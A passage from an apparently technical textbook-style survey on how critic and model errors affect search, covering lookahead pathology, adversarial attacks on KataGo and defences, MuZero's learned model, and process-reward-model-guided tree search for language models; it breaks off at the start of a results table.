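Minimax turns random scores into a near-certain win after three moves and a near-certain loss after four. The player who moves last chooses the most favorable of the random scores, and the levels above magnify that advantage. Averaging instead halves the random spread around 0 with each level, from 0.5 after one move to 0.06 after four. Silver and colleagues gave this as a possible reason for AlphaZero's success with averages, since approximation errors tend to cancel across a large subtree, while minimax passes the largest ones up to the root.

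Averaging can also undervalue a position. Suppose one of the four moves is worth 1, the others are worth 0, and the critic is perfect. The position is worth 1 because the agent can take the good move. The maximum gives 1, while a plain average gives 0.25. Monte Carlo tree search reduces this bias by weighting each move's value by its number of visits. Once 90 per cent of the visits go to the good move, the average is 0.9, and it approaches 1 as the search continues. But visits also concentrate on moves that the critic overrates, so the method keeps part of the maximum's upward bias.

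For the errors to cancel, they must also differ from leaf to leaf. If the critic overrates every position in a subtree by 0.8, the average over a thousand leaves is still 0.8 too high.

### Lookahead pathology

In the early 1980s Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found artificial games in which a deeper minimax search chose worse moves. Researchers call this harm *lookahead pathology*. The designer of these games, called P-games, assigns a win or a loss to each final position independently. The value of one position therefore helps little in predicting the values of its neighbours, and each further level of maxima and minima magnifies the errors of the scoring function, as in the table above.

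According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), a 2010 study by Nau and colleagues reconciled the competing explanations of lookahead pathology with three factors. Pathology is worst in games with many moves per position, because each maximum or minimum is then taken over more noisy scores. It is also worse when nearby positions differ greatly in true value. When they usually share the same value, a deeper search collects many noisy estimates of that value, and in two earlier models correlation between neighbouring positions was enough to remove the pathology from minimax. The third factor is the coarseness of the scoring function, since a function with only a few possible outputs produces many ties and cannot rank the moves. Nau and colleagues found pathology in some parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, but did not find it to be widespread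 in real games.

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search can show the same effect. They studied its standard form, UCT, which has no learned policy prior. At each position it takes the move with the highest value of

average score + c · √( log(visits to the position) / visits to the move )

and at the end it plays the move with the highest average. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

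Researchers invented a family of games in which every position is a win for one side. If the player to move is losing, every move keeps the loss. If the player is winning, one move chosen at random keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability, the *critical rate*. At a rate of 0, no move loses a won position, and at a rate of 1, every winning position has exactly one winning move. For comparison with a real game, the researchers used deep searches by the chess program Stockfish to estimate how many moves lose in sampled chess positions. In about 40 to 50 per cent of the positions, more than 90 per cent of the alternative moves changed the result. Late in the game, most positions had a rate near 0 or near 1.

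Their theorem concerns games with a critical rate of 1. If UCT runs N simulations and its exploration constant c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), it shows lookahead pathology even when the critic is perfect. For 1,000 simulations, the theorem requires c to be at least about 8,500, whereas the usual theoretical value for scores between 0 and 1 is about 1.4. A constant this large makes the exploration term outweigh any difference in scores, so the search spreads its visits evenly over the whole tree.

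When UCT spreads its visits evenly, averaging hides the right move, even if a perfect critic evaluates the leaves. With a critical rate of 1 and two moves per position, the player is winning in 100 per cent of the positions one level below the right move and 50 per cent of those one level below the wrong move. The figures are 50 and 25 per cent at two levels, 75 and 62.5 at three, and 37.5 and 31.25 at four. The gap halves with each level, and with ten moves per position it shrinks tenfold per level. It soon becomes smaller than the sampling noise in the leaf values, and the choice approaches a random guess. A maximum backup with the same critic would find the right move by looking one step ahead.

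The experiments are more relevant to practice than the theorem because they used ordinary exploration constants and imperfect critics. The researchers scored each position by sampling from the scores Stockfish gave to real chess positions that were won or lost. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT with between 10 and 100,000 simulations. They then compared how often it found a correct move with its accuracy at 10 simulations. With a critical rate of 1, more search eventually lowered accuracy at every exploration constant and branching factor they reported. At 0.9, accuracy declined mainly when positions had many moves and exploration was strong, and at 0.5 the decline almost vanished. Minimax also became less accurate, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

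When Nguyen and Ramanujan gave UCT the true value of every position, accuracy declined only with strong exploration. The decline at ordinary exploration constants therefore requires the critic's errors as well as the structure of the game. These errors were drawn at random for each position, so neighbouring positions had unrelated errors, unlike those of a trained network. Nguyen and Ramanujan left open whether real games produce the effect, and they recommend that anyone using UCT plot performance against the amount of search before relying on it. On the classic P-games, which had to be small enough to fit in memory, UCT showed hardly any pathology.

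Performance can also decline with more search for reasons unrelated to value errors. In *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, Moerland, Deichler and colleagues (2020) trained an AlphaZero-style agent with an exact model on three control tasks, keeping total computing time the same for each amount of search. The agent did best with 8, 32 and 32 simulations per action on the three tasks, and worse with more. On a car-driving task it completed 332 practice episodes with 32 simulations per action but only 93 with 128. Longer searches left less time for practice, so the result concerns how to divide a training budget and does not show that search made any single decision worse.

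### The attack on KataGo

Random errors tend to cancel, and ordinary opponents rarely lead a strong Go program into the positions it misjudges most badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to lead KataGo into such positions. KataGo has AlphaZero's basic design, and its training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on an Nvidia V100, a machine-learning chip. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches with 4,096 visits (simulations) per move.

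Wang et al. (2023) trained a second program, the *adversary*, against a frozen copy of KataGo, the *victim*, using a method they call *victim-play*. The adversary started from a random network and learned only from its own moves, because learning from the victim's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it searched, it predicted the victim's replies with the victim's network, whereas an ordinary search uses the searcher's own network for both players. This required running the victim's network on any position but not access to its weights. Since a random player loses every game against KataGo, the researchers started with early, weak versions of the victim, moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose, and then gave the victim more search.

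The first adversary took 20 GPU-days to train, or 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9 per cent of its games against the victim playing without search, by getting it to pass too early under the scoring rules used for computer Go. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Training the adversary again, against the repaired victim, produced an attack that exploits the critic's misjudgement of the board. In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group, which the victim surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it, which decides the game. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 per cent of the compute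 used to train KataGo.

The cyclic adversary won all of its 1,048 games against the repaired victim without search, and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games when the victim used 4,096 visits. When the victim played without the passing rule, the adversary won 97.3 per cent. It won 82 per cent against a victim using a million visits per move and 72 per cent against one using 10 million. Each of these last two figures comes from only 50 games, so the rate at 10 million visits could plausibly lie between about 58 and 84 per cent. The adversary used only 600 visits, and giving it more search did not improve its results.

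The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. It therefore wins by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo, not by playing better Go. Its moves are useful only against opponents that misjudge cyclic groups.

For most of a typical game, the victim's critic put its chance of winning above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, notes that the victim could remain confident many moves after its position was irreversibly lost. Its true chance of winning was then close to zero, so the value error was almost as large as possible, and a bound that depends on the critic's largest error is useless.

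KataGo's search did not repair the error because the critic made the same mistake at nearly every leaf. The critic overrates a position with an encircled ring, and it also overrates the positions two, five and ten moves later, as long as the ring is still on the board. Averaging over thousands of such leaves returns the same wrong answer. Only a line that reaches the capture produces a correct score, and the scores along the way do not steer the search toward that line. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Beyond the Board*, a later article about the project, similarly suggested that the attacks push the collapse too far ahead for the network to detect a problem.

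This case differs from lookahead pathology, because more search made KataGo harder to beat. Wang and colleagues also found that the victim judged decisive positions more accurately when it searched more. But the adversary still won roughly seven games in ten after the victim's search was raised from 4,096 to 10 million visits. At that level, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The victim loses because the adversary's training selects for positions that the victim's critic overrates, and the victim's own search, which favours high scores, steers into them.

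Other networks also have this weakness. The adversary had trained only on KataGo, yet it won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and used it without computer help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine handicap stones, a very large head start.

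KataGo has the advantage in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 in a match in which he received a two-stone handicap. Before the match, many experts had said that even one win would be a success. The attacker, by contrast, could give KataGo nine stones and still win, though the two contests used different versions of the program.

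### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training the program against the attack by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 per cent at 100,000. It still won by capturing a ring, but played slightly differently.

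Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They wanted a program that avoids blunders a human would not make and that an attacker cannot defeat with little training compute. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Each row shows a different attacker, so the defences cannot be compared directly across rows.

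| Victim | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| Trained on cyclic positions, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| Trained on cyclic positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| Trained on cyclic positions, May 2024 | – | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | – | 42% at 65,536 |
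| Vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 |

The developer's defence, which relied on selected positions, stopped known attacks but did not cover new ones. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack against the December 2023 network, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits after training with 6 per cent of the victim's compute, though it worked less well against deeper search. The developer added positions from the new attacks to the training data in February 2024. The attacker in the May 2024 row of the table was trained afterwards and used a larger ring.

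The second defence trained the victim and the adversary alternately over nine rounds. In each round, the victim first trained with 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved victim. By the end, the victim beat all the earlier adversaries when it had at least a modest amount of search. The last adversary, trained with 26 per cent of the victim's training compute, still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A new attacker that had seen none of the intermediate victims, trained with less than 5 per cent of the victim's compute, won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. The defence therefore made search more effective against the new attacker, but the last adversary still succeeded at 16 times as many visits. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the victim to resist them, which made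 it the bottleneck.

KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a vision transformer, an architecture that can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move, but a retrained adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games even when the program used twice as many visits. It even misjudged cyclic positions on an 11×11 board. Tseng and colleagues cite concurrent work in which a hybrid of the two architectures resisted a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable.

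Tseng and colleagues now think self-play is the likely cause. A program that plays only copies of itself rarely faces an opponent that builds rings on purpose, so training does little to correct the critic on such positions. They suggest training against a larger and more varied set of attacks, or with a population of different opponents. They found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, so training on a large enough collection might protect against all attacks.

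KataGo has since switched to transformer networks, which were first officially released in July 2026 and used for self-play from late August, according to its training site. The new networks are stronger and more efficient according to the KataGo log, which contains nothing about cyclic positions. Because the earlier vision transformer had the same weakness, the change of architecture alone gives little reason to expect the new networks to be free of it.

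## Searching inside a learned model of the world: MuZero

KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, so its tree contains only positions that the moves really lead to. MuZero has to learn what its actions do. Its search goes through situations predicted by its learned model, some of which could never occur, and the critic scores those too. The agent can therefore choose a bad action because the critic overrates a situation or because the model predicts one that the actions will not bring about.

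### What the model learns to predict

MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and policies, not the next screen or board. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it on recorded stretches of play. Starting from the internal state for a recorded moment t, the model advances K = 5 steps, each time taking as input the action that the agent really took. After k imagined steps the networks output a reward r_k, a value v_k and a policy p_k, and the loss compares these with the record k steps later:

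loss(t) = Σ_{k=0…K} [ ℓ_r(u_{t+k}, r_k) + ℓ_v(z_{t+k}, v_k) + ℓ_p(π_{t+k}, p_k) ] + c‖θ‖²

Each ℓ measures the gap between a target, written first, and a prediction. The target u is the reward the agent observed, and π is the share of visits that the search gave to each action. The last term discourages large values of the network parameters θ. In board games, the value target z is the final result of the game. In Atari games it is

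z_t = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γ^(n−1) u_{t+n} + γ^n ν_{t+n}

where ν_{t+n} is the value that the search itself computed n steps later. The critic thus learns partly from the search's own estimates, a loop that a later section examines.

Under this loss, the network can save capacity by ignoring any detail of the screen that does not affect rewards, values or policies. But the loss tests the model only on sequences of actions that the agent has taken, while the search also needs predictions for sequences that the agent has not taken.

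### Value equivalence

A model is *value equivalent* if planning in it gives the same values as planning in the real environment, whatever its internal states look like. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the precise definition, which Christopher Grimm and colleagues introduced. It uses the k-step Bellman update, which is the expected reward over k steps of following a policy π, plus the discounted score that some function v gives to the state reached:

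(T_π^k v)(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_{k−1} + γ^k v(s_k) ]

A model is value equivalent to order k, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if this update gives the same result in the model as in the environment for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱. As k grows without limit, the last term vanishes, and the model must give every policy in Π its true value. Grimm and colleagues call this proper value equivalence. If it holds for all deterministic policies, planning in the model finds an optimal policy.

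The guarantee depends on which policies Π contains. A model could be exactly right about a driver who always turns left and wrong about what lies to the right. Grimm and colleagues proved that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence, so reducing the loss also limits that error. But recorded play covers only the policies the agent has followed, and search is useful because it considers others.

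### Two errors in one score

Suppose the search considers h actions from the present state in a deterministic environment. The real rewards would be r₀, r₁ and so on, and the real final state would be s_h. The model predicts rewards r̂₀, r̂₁ and so on, and a final state ŝ_h. The search's score for these actions exceeds their true value by

Σ_{i<h} γ^i (r̂_i − r_i) + γ^h [V̂(ŝ_h) − V̂(s_h)] + γ^h [V̂(s_h) − V(s_h)]

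The last term is the critic's value error at the state that would really follow. The other two terms are *model error*. One comes from errors in the predicted rewards along the way, and the other from a leaf that differs from the real state in a way that changes the critic's score.

With exact rules, only the last term remains, and γ^h shrinks it as the search looks further ahead. In a learned model, each extra step adds another reward error and may move ŝ_h further from s_h. The search takes the sequence with the highest total, so it favours sequences whose totals are inflated by any of the three terms.

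An experimenter can separate value error from model error by replacing one learned part with an exact one. Combining an exact simulator with a learned critic leaves only value error. Using a learned model with an exact critic, or with no critic, leaves only model error.

### What search adds at test time

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero searching with its learned model played as well as a program that searched with the exact rules, even at 10 seconds a move, about 100 times the thinking time used in training. On 57 Atari games, the trained agent's scores improved up to about 100 simulations per search, then levelled off and fell slightly. They suggested that the model is less accurate for Atari than for Go.

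In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched parts of MuZero's search on and off in eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control, 9×9 Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Scores in the table are scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the full program gets 100.

| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
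|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead, for training targets only) | 46.7 |
| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose actions at test time | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Search at test time gave a small boost in most tasks, though it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, the task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. In a separate test without Go, the trained agents scored 7.4 percentage points higher with their usual search than with none. With 625 simulations, more than ten times the usual number in most tasks, they scored 4.7 points lower than with the usual search. Hamrick and colleagues suggested that this drop may have come from model errors that compound over long imagined sequences.

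They then gave the trained agents the exact simulator. Across tasks, this raised the median score by only about 2 points over the usual search. Ms. Pacman scores more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed when the ghosts would stop being edible, which a player cannot see. In Minipacman, a simplified version of the game, agents tested on unfamiliar mazes did worse once the search went beyond 125 simulations with the learned model, but only at 3,125 with the simulator. Because the simulator has no model error, the remaining decline must have come from the critic and the policy prior.

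To isolate the critic, Hamrick and colleagues also replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy prior. Performance fell sharply with any amount of search, even with the exact simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations let the agent look one step ahead along each action and take the one with the highest value. This agent did much worse than one that acted from the policy prior without searching. They attribute the drop to breadth-first search relying on the critic for every action, including those the policy rarely takes, where the critic's errors are largest.

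### Where MuZero's model is accurate

He and colleagues studied the model separately from the critic. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) for 100,000 steps, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) for 1 million steps, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout for 500,000 steps, saving each agent's networks along the way. For a sequence of h actions, they measured the absolute difference between the discounted rewards that the model predicted and those that the environment gave. This is the size of the first term in the formula above, which does not involve the critic.

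The first test used the policy that had produced the training data, for which the model's predictions should be most accurate. Predictions one or two steps ahead were nearly perfect, but the error grew steadily with the horizon, up to the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) the model was trained to predict. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the agent's own behaviour.

In the second test, He and colleagues listed every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error, in all three environments and at every stage of training. The pattern seemed to strengthen during training, possibly because the agent's choices became less varied.

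A third test compared models saved at different points in the same agent's training. Each model was most accurate about the policy that the agent followed at that time. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that the agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because 5 steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards. Such errors limit planning, because a search cannot discover a better policy if the model predicts poor results for it.

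He and colleagues then let the agents plan. They removed the critic from the tree search and scored each leaf by playing random actions inside the model for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout. They ran the search with both the learned model and the exact one, and with either the trained policy prior or a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. They call the search with a uniform prior "free search".

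Free search with the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than with the exact model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the trained prior and enough simulations, planning in the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was much smaller than with the exact model. Planning never beat the prior in Breakout.

The full MuZero agents, with their critic, clearly outperformed the prior in all three environments. The critic probably produced that gain, at least in Breakout, although random play cut off after 32 steps is a crude way to score a leaf. He et al. speculate that MuZero's model helps more by giving the networks a richer way to represent values and policies than by revealing better plans.

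### The policy prior as protection

The prior was introduced to save computation, since a search that starts with promising moves needs fewer simulations. If it did nothing else, a longer search should make up for its absence. With the exact model, the gap between search with the prior and search without it closed as simulations increased. With the learned model, the gap did not close quickly, though Breakout was an exception.

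He and colleagues looked for the reason in Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps. When the trained prior guided the search, the search visited actions in proportions closer to the prior, and the model's error along the imagined sequences was smaller. With a uniform prior, the search explored more widely and the model's errors were larger. The prior learns to match the agent's past behaviour, and the model is most accurate about that behaviour, so the prior keeps the search where the model is reliable.

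MuZero's selection formula shows how strong this effect can be. In a state with four actions and a uniform prior of 0.25, an untried action would have an exploration bonus of 2.2 after 50 simulations, so the search tries all four almost at once. If the trained prior gives one action a probability of 0.01, that bonus is only 0.09. MuZero rescales average scores to lie between 0 and 1 and starts an untried action at 0, so the search won't try this action in the first 50 simulations if another action's average stays above 0.09. Errors in the model or the critic about the untried action then can't affect the choice.

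But the bonus for the same action grows with the length of the search, from 0.32 after 625 simulations to 1.7 after 10,000, by which point the search will have tried the action. The protection therefore weakens in longer searches, which fits the decline that Hamrick and colleagues saw. The protection also shuts out good actions that the agent has rarely taken, since the formula treats them like bad ones. A later section describes the prior as a mathematical penalty on leaving familiar behaviour.

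### Changing what the model learns

These experiments tested MuZero largely as its designers published it in 2019, on small or standard tasks. Other researchers later tried different losses to see if they would produce a better model. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, added a second training signal that requires the model to predict aspects of future observations or of its own future internal states. They trained agents on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on new levels. MuZero already did better than earlier methods, and the extra signal improved it further. The gain was smaller on new tasks with a simulated robot arm. Hamrick and colleagues had also tried training the model to reconstruct observations, and found that this made the model slightly more accurate but did not change its overall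 behaviour.

MuZero's loss may also be flawed. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the family of losses that includes MuZero's is uncalibrated as normally used, which means that minimizing these losses does not always recover the correct model and value function.

A loss that compares values can favour the wrong model. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. A model that samples its prediction from the correct distribution is wrong half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. Training would favour the second model, although the state it predicts never occurs.

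The imaginary state has the right average value, so a deterministic model can be enough to predict values. Voelcker and colleagues agree but find that learning a calibrated stochastic model still has advantages, and they propose corrections to the loss.

### Which prediction errors reach the decision

Researchers often judge a learned model, or *world model*, by its average prediction error. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested whether this average predicts how well an agent plans. They gave every agent an exact critic, so any difference in planning came from the model.

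Their environment is an 8×8 grid. The agent must pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six affect the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe irrelevant details, such as a coloured light and a wandering object. To choose a move, the planner simulates all 256 sequences of four actions, scores each final state with the exact value function and takes the first action of the best sequence. It then searches again from the real state.

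They built 48 models by adding random noise to the true rules. Eight noise levels for the numbers that matter, combined with six for those that do not, gave 48 combinations. Seven more models were neural networks trained on recorded moves, which brings the total to 55. They measured each model's total error, averaged over all twelve numbers and ten predicted steps, and a second quantity, the *decision-relevant prediction error*:

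DRPE = E[ (1/H) Σ_{t=1…H} Σ_j w_j (ŝ_{t,j} − s_{t,j})² ]

Here s_{t,j} is the j-th number describing the true state after t steps, ŝ_{t,j} is the model's prediction of it, and H is 10. The weights w_j sum to 1 and are zero for numbers that do not affect the decision.

Two of the noisy models had total errors of 0.151 and 0.152. The first had all its added noise on irrelevant numbers, and its agent reached the goal in 97 per cent of episodes, the same as with a perfect model. The second had most of its error on relevant numbers, and its agent succeeded in 37 per cent. Across all 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with DRPE.

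Part of this result holds by construction, because the planner never reads the irrelevant numbers, and Wang, Fan and Huang acknowledge that decisions depend on decision-relevant information by definition. The result is informative because it shows how badly the usual measure can rank models. Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version of the game, the light indicated which of two goals was safe. Noise on the light had been harmless in the first version, but now it cut success from 97 to 82 per cent. Similar noise on a number that was still irrelevant did no harm.

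Noise on the relevant numbers also did more damage in deeper searches, while noise on irrelevant numbers was harmless at all three depths tested (one, two and four steps). The critic rounds positions to the nearest cell, so an error has no effect until it moves the imagined agent into the wrong cell. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.35 cells is added at every step and accumulates, a coordinate is off by more than half a cell about 15 per cent of the time after one step and about 48 per cent after four. The planner then picks the best of 256 noisy endpoints, which favours those that noise moved closer to the goal.

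This is the reverse of searching with exact rules and a faulty critic, where looking further ahead usually helps. But the experiment could not have shown a benefit from depth, because its critic was exact. With an exact critic, one step of lookahead through an exact model is already optimal, so extra steps through an inexact model can only add error. MuZero's critic is imperfect, so deeper search may correct some of the critic's errors while adding errors from the model. The gridworld experiment cannot show which effect is larger at a given depth.

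The trained networks also exposed a weakness in the new measure. The network with the lowest DRPE, 0.011, predicted only the six relevant numbers, and its agent succeeded in 4 per cent of episodes because the imagined sequences drifted into states unlike the training data. Another network was trained only on random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but when the agent picked up the key, it predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key". The true value was 1, and the door needed at least 0.5, so the agent never found a plan through the door and never reached the goal.

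DRPE also requires knowing which numbers matter. When Wang, Fan and Huang tried to estimate this from data, about 40 per cent of the weight went to irrelevant numbers, and the measure did no better than total error. In a grid of twelve labelled numbers, the designers know which ones matter, but MuZero's internal state has no labels. MuZero's loss also already omits details that do not affect reward, value or policy, so the contrast between total and relevant error applies more directly to models that predict whole observations. The planner had no policy prior, so the experiment cannot show how much damage a prior would have prevented.

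### How far ahead a faulty model is safe

A mathematical treatment of the same problem asks when a learned model can mislead any planner. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, write J_T(π) for the expected discounted reward of policy π when the transition model T determines what follows each action. Two models T and T′ are *exploitable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

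J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is the real world and T′ the learned model, a planner comparing these two policies would choose the worse one.

Their main theorem is that every pair of models is exploitable on a rich enough set of policies, unless the models rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The set of all policies that choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state is rich enough. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change improves the policy under one model and worsens it under the other, the policies before and after the change form an exploiting pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the models must rank all policies identically. The result still holds if the set contains only near-optimal policies.

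The theorem adds less than the paper's title suggests. If two models do not rank all policies identically, there must already be two policies that they rank in opposite orders, or that one model ranks equally and the other does not. The theorem proves that an opposite ranking always exists, but the reversal may be tiny, and the theorem does not guarantee that a planner will find it.

A more useful result limits the size of the reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the learned model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. No reversal can exceed ε under both models if

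1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

The left side is the effective planning horizon, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. It is also the highest possible value. To keep reversals below 5 per cent of that value, the rule requires δ below 0.005 at a horizon of 10 and below 0.0005 at a horizon of 100. A horizon ten times as long therefore requires a model ten times as accurate, even though the tolerated reversal is also ten times as large.

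This condition is very hard to meet for a model like MuZero's, which always predicts a single next state. In a deterministic environment, such a model is either right about a transition or entirely wrong, and one wrong transition anywhere makes δ equal to 1. The exact version of the bound then guarantees safety only up to a horizon of 1 + ε steps, even if the agent would rarely visit the state where the error occurs. The bound also covers all states and actions equally, so a policy prior that keeps the search near familiar ones does not improve it.

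## Language-model tree search guided by process reward models

MuZero's search can go wrong because of its learned model or its critic. A language model that searches over its own reasoning needs no learned model of the environment, so a bad choice comes either from the critic or from the language model's failure to propose the right step. In mathematical work, the critic is often a process reward model (PRM).

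### What the score means

To train a PRM, researchers collect many worked solutions from a language model, split them into steps and label each step. People can label the steps as correct or incorrect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the trained model's output as an estimate of the probability that a step is correct, given the question and the solution so far. Human labels are expensive, so other methods compute labels from final answers. The language model continues a partial solution several times, and the label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If three of eight continuations succeed, the label is 0.375.

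A closely related recipe skips the labels and fits the critic to single outcomes. As Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, write it, training minimizes the average of

( V̂(question, partial answer) − outcome )²

where the outcome is 1 if the finished answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The best prediction under this rule is the average outcome, so the score estimates how often this particular language model would succeed from here.

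Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, define the value differently, as whether a correct answer is still reachable:

v(s) = r(s) + max over next steps a of v(s + a)

Here r(s) is 1 for a finished solution with the right answer and valid reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The PRM's score estimates the probability that v(s) = 1. The partial solution with three successes in eight has a value of 1 under this definition because at least one continuation works.

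The definitions can lead a search to different choices. After one invalid step, v is 0. A partial solution without mistakes almost always has v = 1, because some continuation would solve the problem, even if this language model would never write it. A correct but aimless opening to an olympiad problem would therefore score near 1 for reachability and perhaps 0.02 for the model's chance of success. A search that will use the same model to finish the solution needs the model's chance of success.

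Published PRMs differ in what their scores represent. According to *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), the PRM from the company Skywork estimates the probability of success, while the one from Alibaba's Qwen team locates the first error. The researchers therefore judge a whole solution by its last step's score with Skywork's PRM and by its lowest step score with Qwen's.

### How each search uses the score

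Best-of-N uses the PRM only after complete solutions have been generated. Cinquin and colleagues sample eight solutions and, in the version that performed best, keep the one whose last step has the highest score. The other methods they tested build a solution piece by piece.

*Greedy search* samples several next steps, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats. *Beam search* keeps several partial solutions at once. With a beam of four and six samples for each, it scores 24 candidates, keeps the four with the highest scores and permanently discards the other 20.

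*Greedy best-first search* keeps a list of all partial solutions, of any length, that it has not yet extended. It repeatedly extends the highest-scoring one with eight new samples and stops when it reaches a finished solution.

Cinquin and colleagues' version of Monte Carlo tree search uses the PRM least. It extends each new branch to a complete solution, scores only that solution, and backs up the average, without using the PRM's scores for partial solutions.

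Best-of-8 selects once, among finished answers, while beam search selects at every step, about nine times per solution in this study. A wrong selection can permanently discard the correct partial solution. If each step keeps it with 95 per cent probability, it remains after nine steps only 63 per cent of the time. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) splits the loss in a similar way. One part is the chance of discarding the correct solution during the search, and another comes from the reward model's errors in the final choice. The bound on that final error does not shrink with more samples or a wider beam.

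Repeated selection also moves the output much further from what the language model would normally write. Best-of-8 can make a given solution at most eight times as likely as it is under ordinary sampling. Greedy search with six candidates per step can make each step up to six times as likely, which multiplies to about 10 million over nine steps. Greedy search can therefore reach a rare solution that the PRM overrates much more easily than best-of-8 can.

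That reach is also the reason to use steering. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model writes a valid step half the time, and a mistake is never repaired. A complete attempt then succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, and best-of-8 finds a right answer less than 1 per cent of the time. Greedy search with eight candidates per step and a perfect critic succeeds 96 per cent of the time. If the critic picks an invalid step one time in ten when a valid one is available, the rate falls to 34 per cent, still far above best-of-8. Steering can help most on problems that the model almost never solves unaided, and least where a handful of attempts already contains a right answer.

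### Best-of-8 against tree search on 23 problem sets

Cinquin and colleagues tested these methods with one language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and its companion PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They averaged accuracy over 23 sets of mathematics problems, from school exercises to competition papers, so a short exam counts as much as a large benchmark.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens generated (millions) |
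|---|---|---|
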